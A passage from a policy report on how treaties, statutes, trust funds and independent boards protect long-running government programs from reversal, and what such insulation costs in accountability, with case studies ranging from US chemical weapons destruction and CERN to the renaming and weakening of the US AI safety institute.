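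American courts cannot enforce many treaties until Congress passes an implementing law. In 2008 the Supreme Court refused to make Texas obey an international court's judgment because no statute required the state to comply. Leaving a treaty does not repeal its implementing law. Congress can also override a treaty within the United States by passing a later statute, although the country then breaks its promise to its treaty partners. A safety rule is therefore more likely to last if it is in both a treaty and a statute, because opponents would have to undo each separately.

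Most treaties require notice before a country leaves. The North Atlantic Treaty, which created the NATO alliance, requires one year's notice. That gives the treaty's supporters time to organize, but a U.S. president who gives notice in the first month of a term can complete the withdrawal with almost three years of the term left. The notice period would have to be about four years to guarantee a presidential election before the withdrawal takes effect.

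Inspections reveal treaty violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors watch members destroy their weapons, and any member can demand a surprise inspection of another. But when Congress implemented the convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A government with a secret AI laboratory would probably want the same exception.

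### Who can take the United States out

The U.S. Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress and the president shared the power to end treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). During the twentieth century, presidents increasingly withdrew from treaties without Congress's approval, and Congress usually let them.

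President Jimmy Carter withdrew from a defense treaty with Taiwan without congressional approval, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who has the power to withdraw from a treaty. Four justices thought the president and Congress should settle that question themselves. Justice Lewis Powell voted for dismissal because Congress had taken no formal action against the withdrawal, but wrote that the Court would have to decide the question if Congress did so.

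A 2019 statute required the president to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In May 2020 the Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and presented its decision as a response to Russian violations (*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020)). The withdrawal took effect six months later.

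The Justice Department defended leaving the Open Skies Treaty without observing the waiting period Congress had required in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). It argued that the requirement interfered with the president's exclusive power to execute treaties and conduct diplomacy. Earlier administrations had claimed that a president could leave a treaty when Congress was silent, but the Trump administration claimed that Congress could not restrict withdrawal even by statute. Congress took no formal action in response.

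In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also forbids spending money on a withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to two committees. It appears to be the first US statute that prohibits a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally.

The claim that presidents alone have the power to end treaties looks weak, because presidents ended treaties on Congress's instructions throughout the nineteenth century. Most specialists think a president may leave a treaty if its terms allow it and Congress has not forbidden it. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that even this view gives presidents too much power, since it relies on the practice that followed *Goldwater v. Carter* rather than on the Constitution's text.

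Even with a good legal argument, a plaintiff would need to show a personal injury, as with the statutory duties to publish, and courts have usually turned away individual members of Congress. The Senate's draft of the NATO law included a procedure for authorizing a lawsuit on behalf of either chamber, but negotiators removed it. In Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, a former Justice Department lawyer expects the department to advise that Trump can leave despite the law.

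Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering withdrawing the United States from NATO (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*). In September, two House members introduced a bill under which any withdrawal would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). The United States had not withdrawn by early November, but a president can weaken an alliance without leaving it. Diplomats quoted in International Business Times UK's *NATO Fears Trump Could Turn Against European Allies if Republicans Lose Congress* were more worried that he would bring troops home than that he would formally withdraw.

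No such law protected other commitments. On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from a United Nations body as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Officials could start immediately, regardless of any notice a treaty required.

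The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992. The United Nations (2026) recorded formal notice of US withdrawal on February 27, with the exit to take effect a year later. The withdrawal did not require a vote in Congress. A future president who wants to rejoin may need approval from two-thirds of the Senate again, although some lawyers think the 1992 approval still counts.

Some countries make it harder to leave treaties, and *Treaty Exit in the United States* (2017) compares American practice with British and South African rules. In early 2017, British and South African courts ruled that ministers needed parliament's approval before giving notice of withdrawal. Britain's case concerned the European Union, and South Africa's concerned the International Criminal Court. South Africa cancelled its notice, but the British Parliament gave its approval within weeks, so requiring a vote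 protects a treaty only if parliament might vote against leaving.

### Destroying the chemical weapons

In 1985 the United States had more than 30,000 tons of chemical weapons, many of them old and some leaking. The Reagan administration wanted to build a newer type. Congress agreed but ordered the Pentagon to destroy the existing stockpile by September 1994. The Army expected this to cost about $1.7 billion. The work finished in July 2023, under the seventh president since the law passed, and cost around $40 billion.

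The Army began destroying its chemical weapons in 1990 on an island in the Pacific. Congress had already begun postponing the deadline for finishing, and by 1992 it had moved the deadline to the end of 2004. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, the month it took effect. The convention gave members ten years from then to destroy their stockpiles and allowed an extension of at most five more.

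By 1994, the U.S. Code already tied the domestic deadline to any treaty the United States ratified. Joining the convention therefore gave the Pentagon more time, at first until April 2007. In 2006, members of the OPCW, which oversees the convention, granted the full extension, to April 29, 2012.

By the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90% of its main declared chemical weapons stockpile, but it had admitted that it would miss the final deadline of 29 April 2012. Russia and Libya would miss it too. That December the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which reaffirmed the deadline without declaring anyone in violation, as the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* explains. The convention allowed no later deadline, so the members in effect agreed to tolerate a breach. In the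 law article *Train Wreck*, Koplow called the American failure "a blatant transgression" of one of the treaty's most fundamental terms.

The United States then aimed to finish by September 30, 2023, and Congress allowed until the end of that year. Workers in Colorado finished in June, and on July 7 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. The Pentagon said this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

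There seems to be no agreed figure for the cost of destroying the US chemical weapons stockpile. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) gives an outside expert's estimate of around $40 billion, while Task & Purpose (2023) repeats a New York Times figure of $42 billion. That is more than $1.3 million a ton. Officials expected cleaning and closing the last two plants to cost another $2 billion to $3 billion (The Hill's *US destroys last of its chemical weapons, ending decades-long effort*, 2023).

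The U.S. program to destroy its chemical weapons cannot be credited entirely to the treaty, because the statute came twelve years before the convention took effect and destruction began seven years before. The U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* has most of the features of a strong duty. It names the responsible official, sets a deadline, and requires immediate notice to Congress of any delay. It also keeps the money in a separate account, outside the budgets of the armed services, which might have preferred to spend it on something else.

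People who lived near the chemical weapons strongly influenced how the Army destroyed them. The Army wanted to burn the weapons, but residents near the Kentucky depot feared the smoke and campaigned for neutralization, which breaks the chemicals down in liquid. Craig Williams, who led the local advisory commission, said the hardest part was getting the military to give up incineration, which it had chosen with no public input (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Congress withheld money for incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado in 1996 and later gave both sites a manager independent of the Army's program.

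The law gives local people other kinds of leverage. A plant can't begin destruction until state regulators approve its permits. The governor appoints nine members to a citizens' commission, seven of them from the affected area. The plant needs new state permits to destroy anything outside the original stockpile, so neighbors have less reason to fear that it will become a permanent waste site.

These rules slowed the work and raised its cost, but they also gave local people a reason to defend the program. The neighbors wanted the weapons gone, and the Pentagon could not ship them to a finished plant elsewhere because Congress had banned moving them across state lines. Kentucky's senators, especially Mitch McConnell, pressed for funding, whereas local interests at Yucca Mountain had worked against the project.

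The convention mainly made it very difficult to stop before the whole stockpile was destroyed. It banned keeping a reserve or making replacements, and inspectors would have reported any halt. American officials also worried that Iran, Russia and Syria would cite the delays as evidence of hypocrisy. But that pressure did not get the last 10% destroyed on time, and after 2012 the deadlines that mattered were American ones. The statute and the neighbors probably did more than the treaty to keep the work going.

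Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile, the world's largest, in 2017, six years before the United States. Western governments have since accused it of using undeclared nerve agents in assassination attempts. Inspectors could verify the destruction of the declared stockpile but could not confirm that the declaration was complete.

### The plutonium agreement

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 metric tons of plutonium from their weapons programs, enough for thousands of bombs. This was an executive agreement, so the Senate did not vote on it. The United States planned to build a plant in South Carolina that would turn its plutonium into fuel for power reactors, making it much harder to use in a weapon.

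Construction of the plant began in 2007 and was expected to cost about $4.8 billion. By 2016 the Department of Energy expected the plant to cost about $17 billion and to take until 2048. The Obama administration proposed instead to dilute the plutonium with other material and bury it in New Mexico, which would be cheaper. But the agreement required both countries to consent to a new method, and Russia objected that the United States could later recover diluted plutonium.

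Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016. His conditions for resuming it included an end to US sanctions and a reduction of American forces in eastern NATO countries. The Trump administration cancelled the half-built plant in 2018, and in October 2025 Putin signed a law ending the agreement. Neither country had disposed of any plutonium under its terms.

Poor relations with Russia would have endangered any agreement after 2014, so the plant was not the only cause of the failure. But the losses a treaty partner would suffer don't protect a program when that partner also wants to leave the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention had nearly 200 members, so a quarrel between two of them could not end it.

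South Carolina was better protected than Russia. The state had accepted plutonium on the understanding that the federal government would later remove it, and a federal statute required the Department of Energy to pay the state up to $100 million a year if it missed its deadlines. The state sued, and in 2020 the government settled for $600 million. When Trump ordered a halt to the dilution program in May 2025 so that companies could use the plutonium as reactor fuel, his order made an exception for legal obligations to South Carolina but none for Russia.

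### The space station's one vote

Foreign partners did not make it unthinkable for the United States to cancel its planned space station, though people often cite the station as proof that such partners protect a program. Canada, Japan and the European countries had joined in 1988, but on June 23, 1993, the US House of Representatives rejected, by just 216 votes to 215, an amendment to cancel it.

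International agreements may have supplied the one-vote margin by which the House kept the space station in June 1993. The next day, the House voted 280 to 150 to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that had attracted few foreign contributors, and Congress ended the project that autumn. The comparison suggests that foreign commitments helped protect the station, but the station also had contractors in many states and a cheaper new design, so the agreements may not explain the different outcomes.

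Russia joined later in 1993, and the following year a similar attempt to cancel the station failed by 123 votes. The station's supporters could now argue that the project employed Russian rocket engineers who might otherwise sell their skills to hostile governments. This gave members of Congress who did not care about space a reason to support it.

Fifteen governments signed the present agreement on the International Space Station in 1998. It is not very binding, since each partner may leave with a year's notice and each one's contribution depends on its own budget process. But the partners need each other's equipment. The Russian section has supplied most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while the American section supplies much of the power. After NASA retired its shuttles in 2011, only Russian capsules carried crews to the station until 2020. The partnership survived Russia's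 full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when many other scientific links with Russia ended.

The partners protected the International Space Station from cancellation better than they protected its planned parts. In 2001 NASA cancelled living quarters and an escape vehicle to control costs. This kept the crew at three for years and left them less time to use the European and Japanese laboratories. In 2005 NASA cancelled a research module that Japan was building for it. In 2012 NASA pulled out of a joint Mars program with Europe to save money, and it did not reverse the decision when Europe complained.

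Partners' losses do not by themselves deter a country from leaving a joint project. Suppose leaving would save the country $2 billion and cost its partners $3 billion. If the partners could impose only $500 million in losses on it in return, by withholding a part or excluding it from the next project, it would still save $1.5 billion by leaving. A treaty's designers should therefore consider what partners could do after a withdrawal, as well as how much they would lose.

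### CERN and the European Space Agency

The European physics laboratory CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA) were established by treaty. Each has its own rules for how members share costs.

| Rule | CERN | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| What members must fund | The basic program, in proportion to national income | The science program and general costs, in proportion to national income |
| What members may choose | A few supplementary programs | Most of the budget, including rockets, exploration and Earth observation |
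| How members set the budget | Two-thirds of those voting | Unanimity on five-year funding for mandatory work, then two-thirds on each year's budget |
| Who gets the contracts | Mostly the lowest suitable bidder, with some balancing between countries | Companies in each country, roughly in proportion to its contribution |
| When an exit takes effect | The end of the year after notice | The end of the year after notice, with a share of earlier commitments still to pay |

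CERN members can't fund only the experiments they like. A new government that wants to save money must either persuade the other members to accept a smaller budget or withdraw from CERN. Only Yugoslavia and Spain have left, and Spain later rejoined. Austria announced in May 2009 that it would leave, but scientists protested and its chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks.

The CERN treaty does not prevent budget cuts. In 1996 Germany, the largest contributor, was short of money after reunification, and the members agreed to reduce CERN's budget even though they had approved the Large Hadron Collider two years earlier. The treaty kept Germany paying, though at a lower rate, and CERN later borrowed money to finish the collider.

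ESA's mandatory science program has similar protection, but one reluctant member can hold down its five-year funding. The optional programs rely more on political support, which the agency builds by sending contracts back to the countries that fund them. A government that cuts its contribution can expect complaints from its own companies. Distributing contracts this way makes spacecraft more expensive, because the best supplier may be in a country that isn't due the work. Members are allowed to leave an optional program if its cost rises by more than 20%.

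### Terms that are hard to change

Treaties can be hard to adjust when circumstances change. A single negative vote can block an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so when its deadline became unrealistic, the members overlooked a breach instead of changing the date. Under the plutonium agreement, the United States found a cheaper method but needed the consent of Russia, with which it was in dispute, whereas a domestic agency would only have needed to persuade Congress.

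Negotiators can reduce the problem by putting technical details in an annex that is easier to revise. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its lists of controlled chemicals. In November 2019 its members added the nerve agents known as Novichok, about twenty months after someone used one in an attack in Britain. That is quick for diplomacy, but probably too slow for a list of AI tests. Like a statute, a treaty on AI would need to separate fixed duties from tests that experts can revise.

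Diplomats also settle most of the terms before any legislature sees them. The Senate can attach conditions to its approval, as it did with 28 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it can't easily reopen a bargain that dozens of countries have accepted. The House has no vote on a treaty, although it must later help to fund it. With a sole executive agreement, neither chamber votes on the terms. An administration could use such an agreement to protect its own policy after Congress had refused to do so.

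For a state AGI project, the harder problem is how partners would respond if a new government broke its safety commitments. In a trade dispute, they can raise tariffs. But if two states have promised to halt work when a test goes badly and one carries on, the obvious response is for the other to carry on too, which increases the danger. Partners would need another penalty, such as cutting off computer chips or shared research, and it would work only if the government breaking the rule badly needed those things. The same would apply within a joint international AGI project.

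## What insulation costs in accountability

Treaty partners can punish a government for breaking a promise, even if voters elected it to do so. The other devices also give voters less power to change policy through elections.

Voters rarely know in advance which policies will work, but they can see when one has failed and elect people who promise to change it. If the new government can't change it, voters can't correct the mistake. Officials who know that an election can't change their program also have less reason to explain themselves. This objection to insulation is strongest for very long programs, because their founders know least about conditions in the program's final decades. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning when it let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission.

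Protecting some programs also exposes the rest to deeper cuts. If two-thirds of a budget is protected, a government that wants to cut the total by 10% has to cut everything else by 30%. Government Executive points out that agencies with large fees and influential clients are the most likely to win protection, so programs for poorer people may bear more of the cuts.

### Binding a later majority

Entrenchment means passing laws that a later legislature can't repeal in the ordinary way. Most legal scholars who have written about it think it unwise and unconstitutional, but Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* that legislatures should be free to use it. In their example, a law bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds rule itself. If the two-thirds rule did not protect itself, a later simple majority could repeal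 it first and then the ban.

Posner and Vermeule conclude that a legal obstacle to a later majority deserves no more suspicion than a physical one. A legislature that dislikes bicycles could replace a park's smooth paths with gravel instead of entrenching a ban on them, and a later majority that wanted bicycles back would have to pay for new paths. Nobody thinks the gravel is unconstitutional, though it may keep bicycles out just as well as the ban. Posner and Vermeule add that entrenchment has benefits, such as lower interest rates for a government that can't easily repudiate its debts. Some fear that a reckless majority might abuse entrenchment, but they reply that such a majority could already abolish the military or give away the treasury.

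The gravel comparison leaves out that a later majority can remove the gravel if it is willing to pay, whereas a 60% majority facing a two-thirds rule has to win over some of its opponents, however much it is willing to spend. A legislature also has to pay to lay gravel, but adopting a two-thirds rule costs it almost nothing, so it has little reason to use such rules sparingly.

Posner and Vermeule took no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, replied that this made their case incoherent and warned that interest groups could use entrenchment to burden later generations. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, objected that entrenchment would let a bare majority pass what amounts to a constitutional amendment. They would generally accept an entrenched law only if it passed by the same supermajority needed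 to repeal it, because a supermajority requirement should produce better laws.

Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, thinks little is at stake in this debate. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a later Congress can ignore any attempt to bind it. In practice, legislatures use "soft" entrenchment, which makes change harder without forbidding it. In 2011 Congress capped much of its own spending for ten years, and later Congresses relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

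Trust funds, boards and the other devices are all soft in this sense, so voters can eventually correct a mistake, but later and with more difficulty. Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that delay can do lasting harm. Suppose most voters want a slightly stricter pollution limit every year, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote. The limit stays the same for several years. Once opinion has moved far enough, two-thirds will support a small change each year. The law is then as unstable as an ordinary one, but less popular because the limit stays years behind what the majority wants.

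### Voting on the money every year

Chafetz (2020) argues in *Protecting Congress's Power of the Purse and the Rule of Law* that legislators should keep regular control of money because inaction then favors them. If Congress gives the executive a power permanently and later regrets it, a president who likes the power can veto the repeal. If the power expires, the president has to persuade Congress to grant it again. Annual appropriations give Congress the same advantage over spending, and either chamber can refuse them alone.

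Parliament learned from fighting English kings to keep the Crown dependent on regular votes. After the revolution of 1688, it replaced most of the Crown's lifetime revenue with short grants. It also made the penalties for mutiny expire each year, so a monarch who wanted a disciplined army had to call Parliament to renew them. American colonists used the same power in pettier disputes. In 1751, as Chafetz recounts, South Carolina's assembly stopped paying the governor's rent after he blocked bills it wanted.

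Chafetz therefore opposes even a two-year budget resolution, because it would take a source of leverage away from Congress every other year. He would also make funding depend on its conditions, so that a president who ignored a condition on the grounds that it was unconstitutional would also lose the money.

Chafetz's argument is mainly about Congress's power over presidents, and it helps voters only if legislators use that power on their behalf. The same power also endangers long programs, because either chamber can threaten a program's funding to win an unrelated dispute. Annual votes also matter less if the president won't spend what Congress provides. In 2017 Chafetz wrote that presidents had largely obeyed the impoundment law, but the cancellations of 2025 and 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

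### People who can't vote yet

Defenders of insulation reply that children and people not yet born also have a stake in these programs. They will live with today's nuclear waste and debts but have no vote, and a legislature that shields a program from the next election may be protecting their interests.

Many people who are too young to vote when a program begins will be able to vote before it ends. A child who is eight when Congress passes a thirty-year law can vote for its last twenty years, but the law may prevent her from getting the policies she wants.

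Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next. In 1789 he calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and he proposed that every law should expire by then. James Madison replied that each expiry date would set off a violent struggle between people who wanted to revive the old law and people who wanted to change it. Posner and Vermeule add that binding the unborn is no special reason to oppose entrenchment, because ordinary laws also bind people who never agreed to them, though by the same reasoning the unborn are no special reason to support it either.

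The defenders' reply is most convincing where a mistake would be irreversible. If a government releases a dangerous AI system, later voters may be unable to undo the damage, but if it waits, they can usually still go ahead. A rule that delays an irreversible step therefore leaves them more choices, unlike a rule that commits them to finishing a particular machine. Waiting can also do harm, for instance when the project would have produced a medicine. Future citizens can't contradict anyone who claims to speak for them, whether that person wants to build something or to stop it.

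### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 Congress put almost everything nuclear in the United States, including weapons, reactors and research, under the Atomic Energy Commission. Its five members had staggered terms, and the president could dismiss them only for faults listed in the law. The law also kept most technical information about weapons and nuclear materials secret. Congress relied on one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, to oversee the commission for the rest of Congress and the public.

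In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the industry and to license its reactors. A commissioner who refused a license for safety reasons was holding back an industry the commission was supposed to promote. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did little to correct this conflict, because its members had become nuclear power's main supporters in Congress.

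In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s, for the larger reactors that companies were starting to order, put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths. The commission didn't publish the update, and released the papers from it only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue. By then, public hearings had revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work.

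Congress split the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency took over the research and the weapons plants, which still had no outside regulator. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

Secrecy and the conflicting duties probably did more harm than the commissioners' protected terms. A president who could dismiss them at will would first have needed to know about the unpublished update, and might also have preferred to keep it quiet. The Joint Committee had access to secrets, but its members still weren't critical. A secret AI project that reported to only one committee would run the same risk.

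### The Space Launch System

The Space Launch System, NASA's rocket for sending astronauts back to the Moon, went uncorrected even though Congress voted on its funding every year. In 2010 Congress specified by law how much the rocket must lift. It also told NASA to use existing contracts and parts from the space shuttle and a cancelled rocket where practicable, and set a goal of having the main elements working by the end of 2016.

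The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2019 that NASA had paid more than $200 million in award fees on the main contracts for the Space Launch System rocket and its crew capsule while the work fell further behind. In 2022, before the rocket's first flight that November, NASA's inspector general told Congress that each of the first four flights would cost $4.1 billion, including the capsule and ground systems but excluding money already spent on development. He called this unsustainable. In 2023, senior NASA officials told GAO that the rocket was unaffordable at its current cost.

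In May 2025 the White House proposed retiring the rocket after its third flight. Two months later Congress provided another $4.1 billion for the rockets for the fourth and fifth missions.

Congress itself protected the program, largely because it supported jobs in states such as Alabama and Louisiana. Annual votes give power to legislators, and in this case the most influential ones wanted the spending. Taxpayers elsewhere each had too little at stake to contest it.

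The rocket's supporters can reasonably argue that without protection it might have produced nothing, like the previous Moon program. The White House had moved to cancel that program in 2010 after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it, and no private company then had a comparable rocket. But the law kept NASA tied to shuttle technology long after cheaper rockets became available.

Congress did correct one mistake. Its annual spending laws had required NASA to launch a probe to Jupiter's moon Europa on the Space Launch System. Congress dropped the requirement because NASA had no rocket to spare and worried that vibration might damage the probe. The probe left on a commercial rocket in October 2024, under a launch contract worth about $178 million.

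### Repairs that let voters correct mistakes

Designers can keep much of a program's protection and still give later voters ways to correct mistakes. Each of these also gives opponents a chance to reverse the program, so designers should include them where an uncorrected mistake would do more harm than a reversal.

A review date requires somebody to examine a program at a set time while the work continues. The requirement takes away little protection, but the review may change nothing. A stronger version ends the program if its costs rise too far, unless somebody defends it. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the Pentagon must cancel a weapon whose unit cost has risen far above its estimate unless the defense secretary certifies that the country needs it and has no cheaper alternative. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile after its estimated cost had risen 81%, to about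 $141 billion. The officials who certify a weapon usually want it, so somebody else should do the review.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Renewal can become a habit, as it did with the Mutiny Act, which Parliament passed every year for almost two centuries. A useful law can also lapse because legislators can't agree. In 1990 Congress began compensating people who had become ill after nuclear tests in Nevada. The program expired in June 2024 while the two chambers disagreed about expanding it, and Congress restored it only in July 2025. For a dangerous project, the sunset clause should apply only to the permission to build, so that if legislators deadlock, the work stops and the duty to test remains.

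Comply-or-explain duties let officials depart from a rule or from expert advice if they publish their reasons. Britain used the idea in its 1992 code for company boards, and shareholders who disliked a company's explanation could sell their shares. Britain's climate law and the safety board for the US weapons plants use versions of it. Such a duty fails if the audience can't punish a bad explanation, or if officials can keep the explanation secret or reuse the same vague paragraph every year. The official who makes the decision should publish the reasons under their own name before it takes effect.

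Legislative audit gives legislators their own source of facts. In 1667 Parliament set up a board to check how Charles II's officials had spent money meant for a war, and Congress created GAO in 1921. Auditors need access and enough staff, and Chafetz reports that Congress's own capacity to investigate has declined for decades. Auditors also can't make anyone act on their findings. Congress kept funding the Space Launch System after auditors found the program's problems.

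Elected politicians could also be allowed to override an insulated rule, but only in a recorded vote. In the United States this usually takes a new law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that chambers of Congress could not veto executive decisions on their own. Congress could also adopt a procedural rule against considering any bill that suspends a safety test, unless a majority waives the rule in a recorded vote. Chafetz proposes a similar rule against paying officials whom Congress holds in contempt. He concedes that members can waive such rules but thinks the rules still have some influence.

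Voters learn little from a recorded vote if party leaders put the override in a large spending bill, since members can say they voted for the rest of the bill. Canada handles this better. Its legislatures can override some constitutional rights only by saying so expressly in a law, and each override expires after five years unless they renew it, which gives voters an election in between.

Asymmetric rules make a safeguard easier to tighten than to loosen. Suppose a seven-member board decides which tests an AI system must pass, and it takes three votes to add a test but five to remove one. A new government with only four supporters on the board can't remove a test, while any three members worried about a new danger can quickly add one.

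Under a US rule of this kind, the Department of Energy can raise efficiency standards for household appliances but not lower them. In 2004 an appeals court used it to stop the department from weakening an air-conditioner standard issued in the last days of the previous administration. The rule does not bind Congress, which cancelled several recent appliance rules by simple majorities in 2025.

On the seven-member board, a test would survive even if four members thought it useless. Tests could accumulate until the project's supporters lost patience and persuaded Congress to abolish the board. Rappaport and McGinnis would also object that adding a test is easier than removing it. As a compromise, three members could impose a test for one year. It would then lapse unless five voted to make it permanent, the same number needed to remove a permanent test. Members may still disagree about whether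 a change tightens or loosens testing. For example, keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to cheat, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check the test.

The table suggests a repair for each device.

| Device | Accountability it removes | Who loses it | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated trust fund | The yearly comparison with other needs | Legislators, and people who rely on unprotected programs | Public audits, and a review date for the fee and the fund's purpose |
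| Multi-year and advance appropriations | The yearly chance to stop or redirect the work | The next legislature and the voters who elected it | An outside review if costs pass a set limit |
| Statutory duty | The freedom to respond to new facts without changing the law | Agency heads and the president | Comply-or-explain for technical details, with the core duty left in place |
| Independent board | The power to replace the people who decide | The president and the president's voters | An override by recorded vote that expires after the next election, with asymmetric rules for safeguards |
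| Contractor-operated laboratory | Direct supervision and access to information | Officials, legislators and neighbors | Legislative audit with a right to see the contractor's records |
| Treaty | The power to change the terms by a domestic vote | Legislators, especially in a chamber that never voted on the treaty | Regular review meetings, and freedom for each member to adopt stricter rules |

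## How government AI safety bodies have fared when priorities changed

In November 2023 the United States and Britain each set up a government institute to test advanced AI. Neither institute had a founding statute or a director with a protected term, and both countries changed government within fifteen months. Both institutes still exist under new names. The British one has kept its funding and its standing with AI companies, while the American one has lost three directors and stopped publishing its results.

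### Executive Order 14110 and the first new name

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry, so Congress never voted on the reporting rules.

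On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which he could do without Congress. Three days later he signed a replacement that effectively ended the testing requirements, which had lasted less than fifteen months.

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation. The Commerce Department had created it at Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute could not compel anyone, so it worked through voluntary agreements, including ones that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), and that same month Fortune (2025) reported fears of deep staff cuts.

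In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the center's new duties in full. The center would still test AI systems, but focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It therefore had to find faults in American AI systems while defending the companies that made them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to both license and promote reactors.

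The center's testing seems to have changed less than its mission statement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said in 2026 that the center was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

### What the Associated Press found

The center's serious troubles began in April 2026, more than a year after the change of government, when the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. It did so partly because he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

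In June officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. They presented this as a pause while the administration carried out a new executive order, under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

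The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The center received its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order covers only non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so the center would presumably have kept its name if Congress had set it in statute.

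The Associated Press described the result on November 8, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that a White House office had recently become the center's informal supervisor. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, published in October, supports the former officials' account. It relayed a plan for three senior officials from the center to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

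### Whether closeness to the president helps

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others replied that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

This reply has some merit. The center had little influence while it sat three levels down in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the government blocked two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks. The center had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that the test results mattered much less than a struggle among the president's advisers. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Kratsios, one of the center's prospective supervisors, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources." In Britain,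 the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, without obvious harm to the institute's work.

But the other prospective supervisor is Cairncross, who helped to stop the center's publications. His office has also refused to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement it reached in September after a nonprofit sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). No extra appropriation had arrived by November. If only the White House sees a test result, the center can influence the president but can't warn Congress or the public when the president ignores the result. The British arrangement is safer because AI companies' published safety documents describe what the institute found.

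### The British institute

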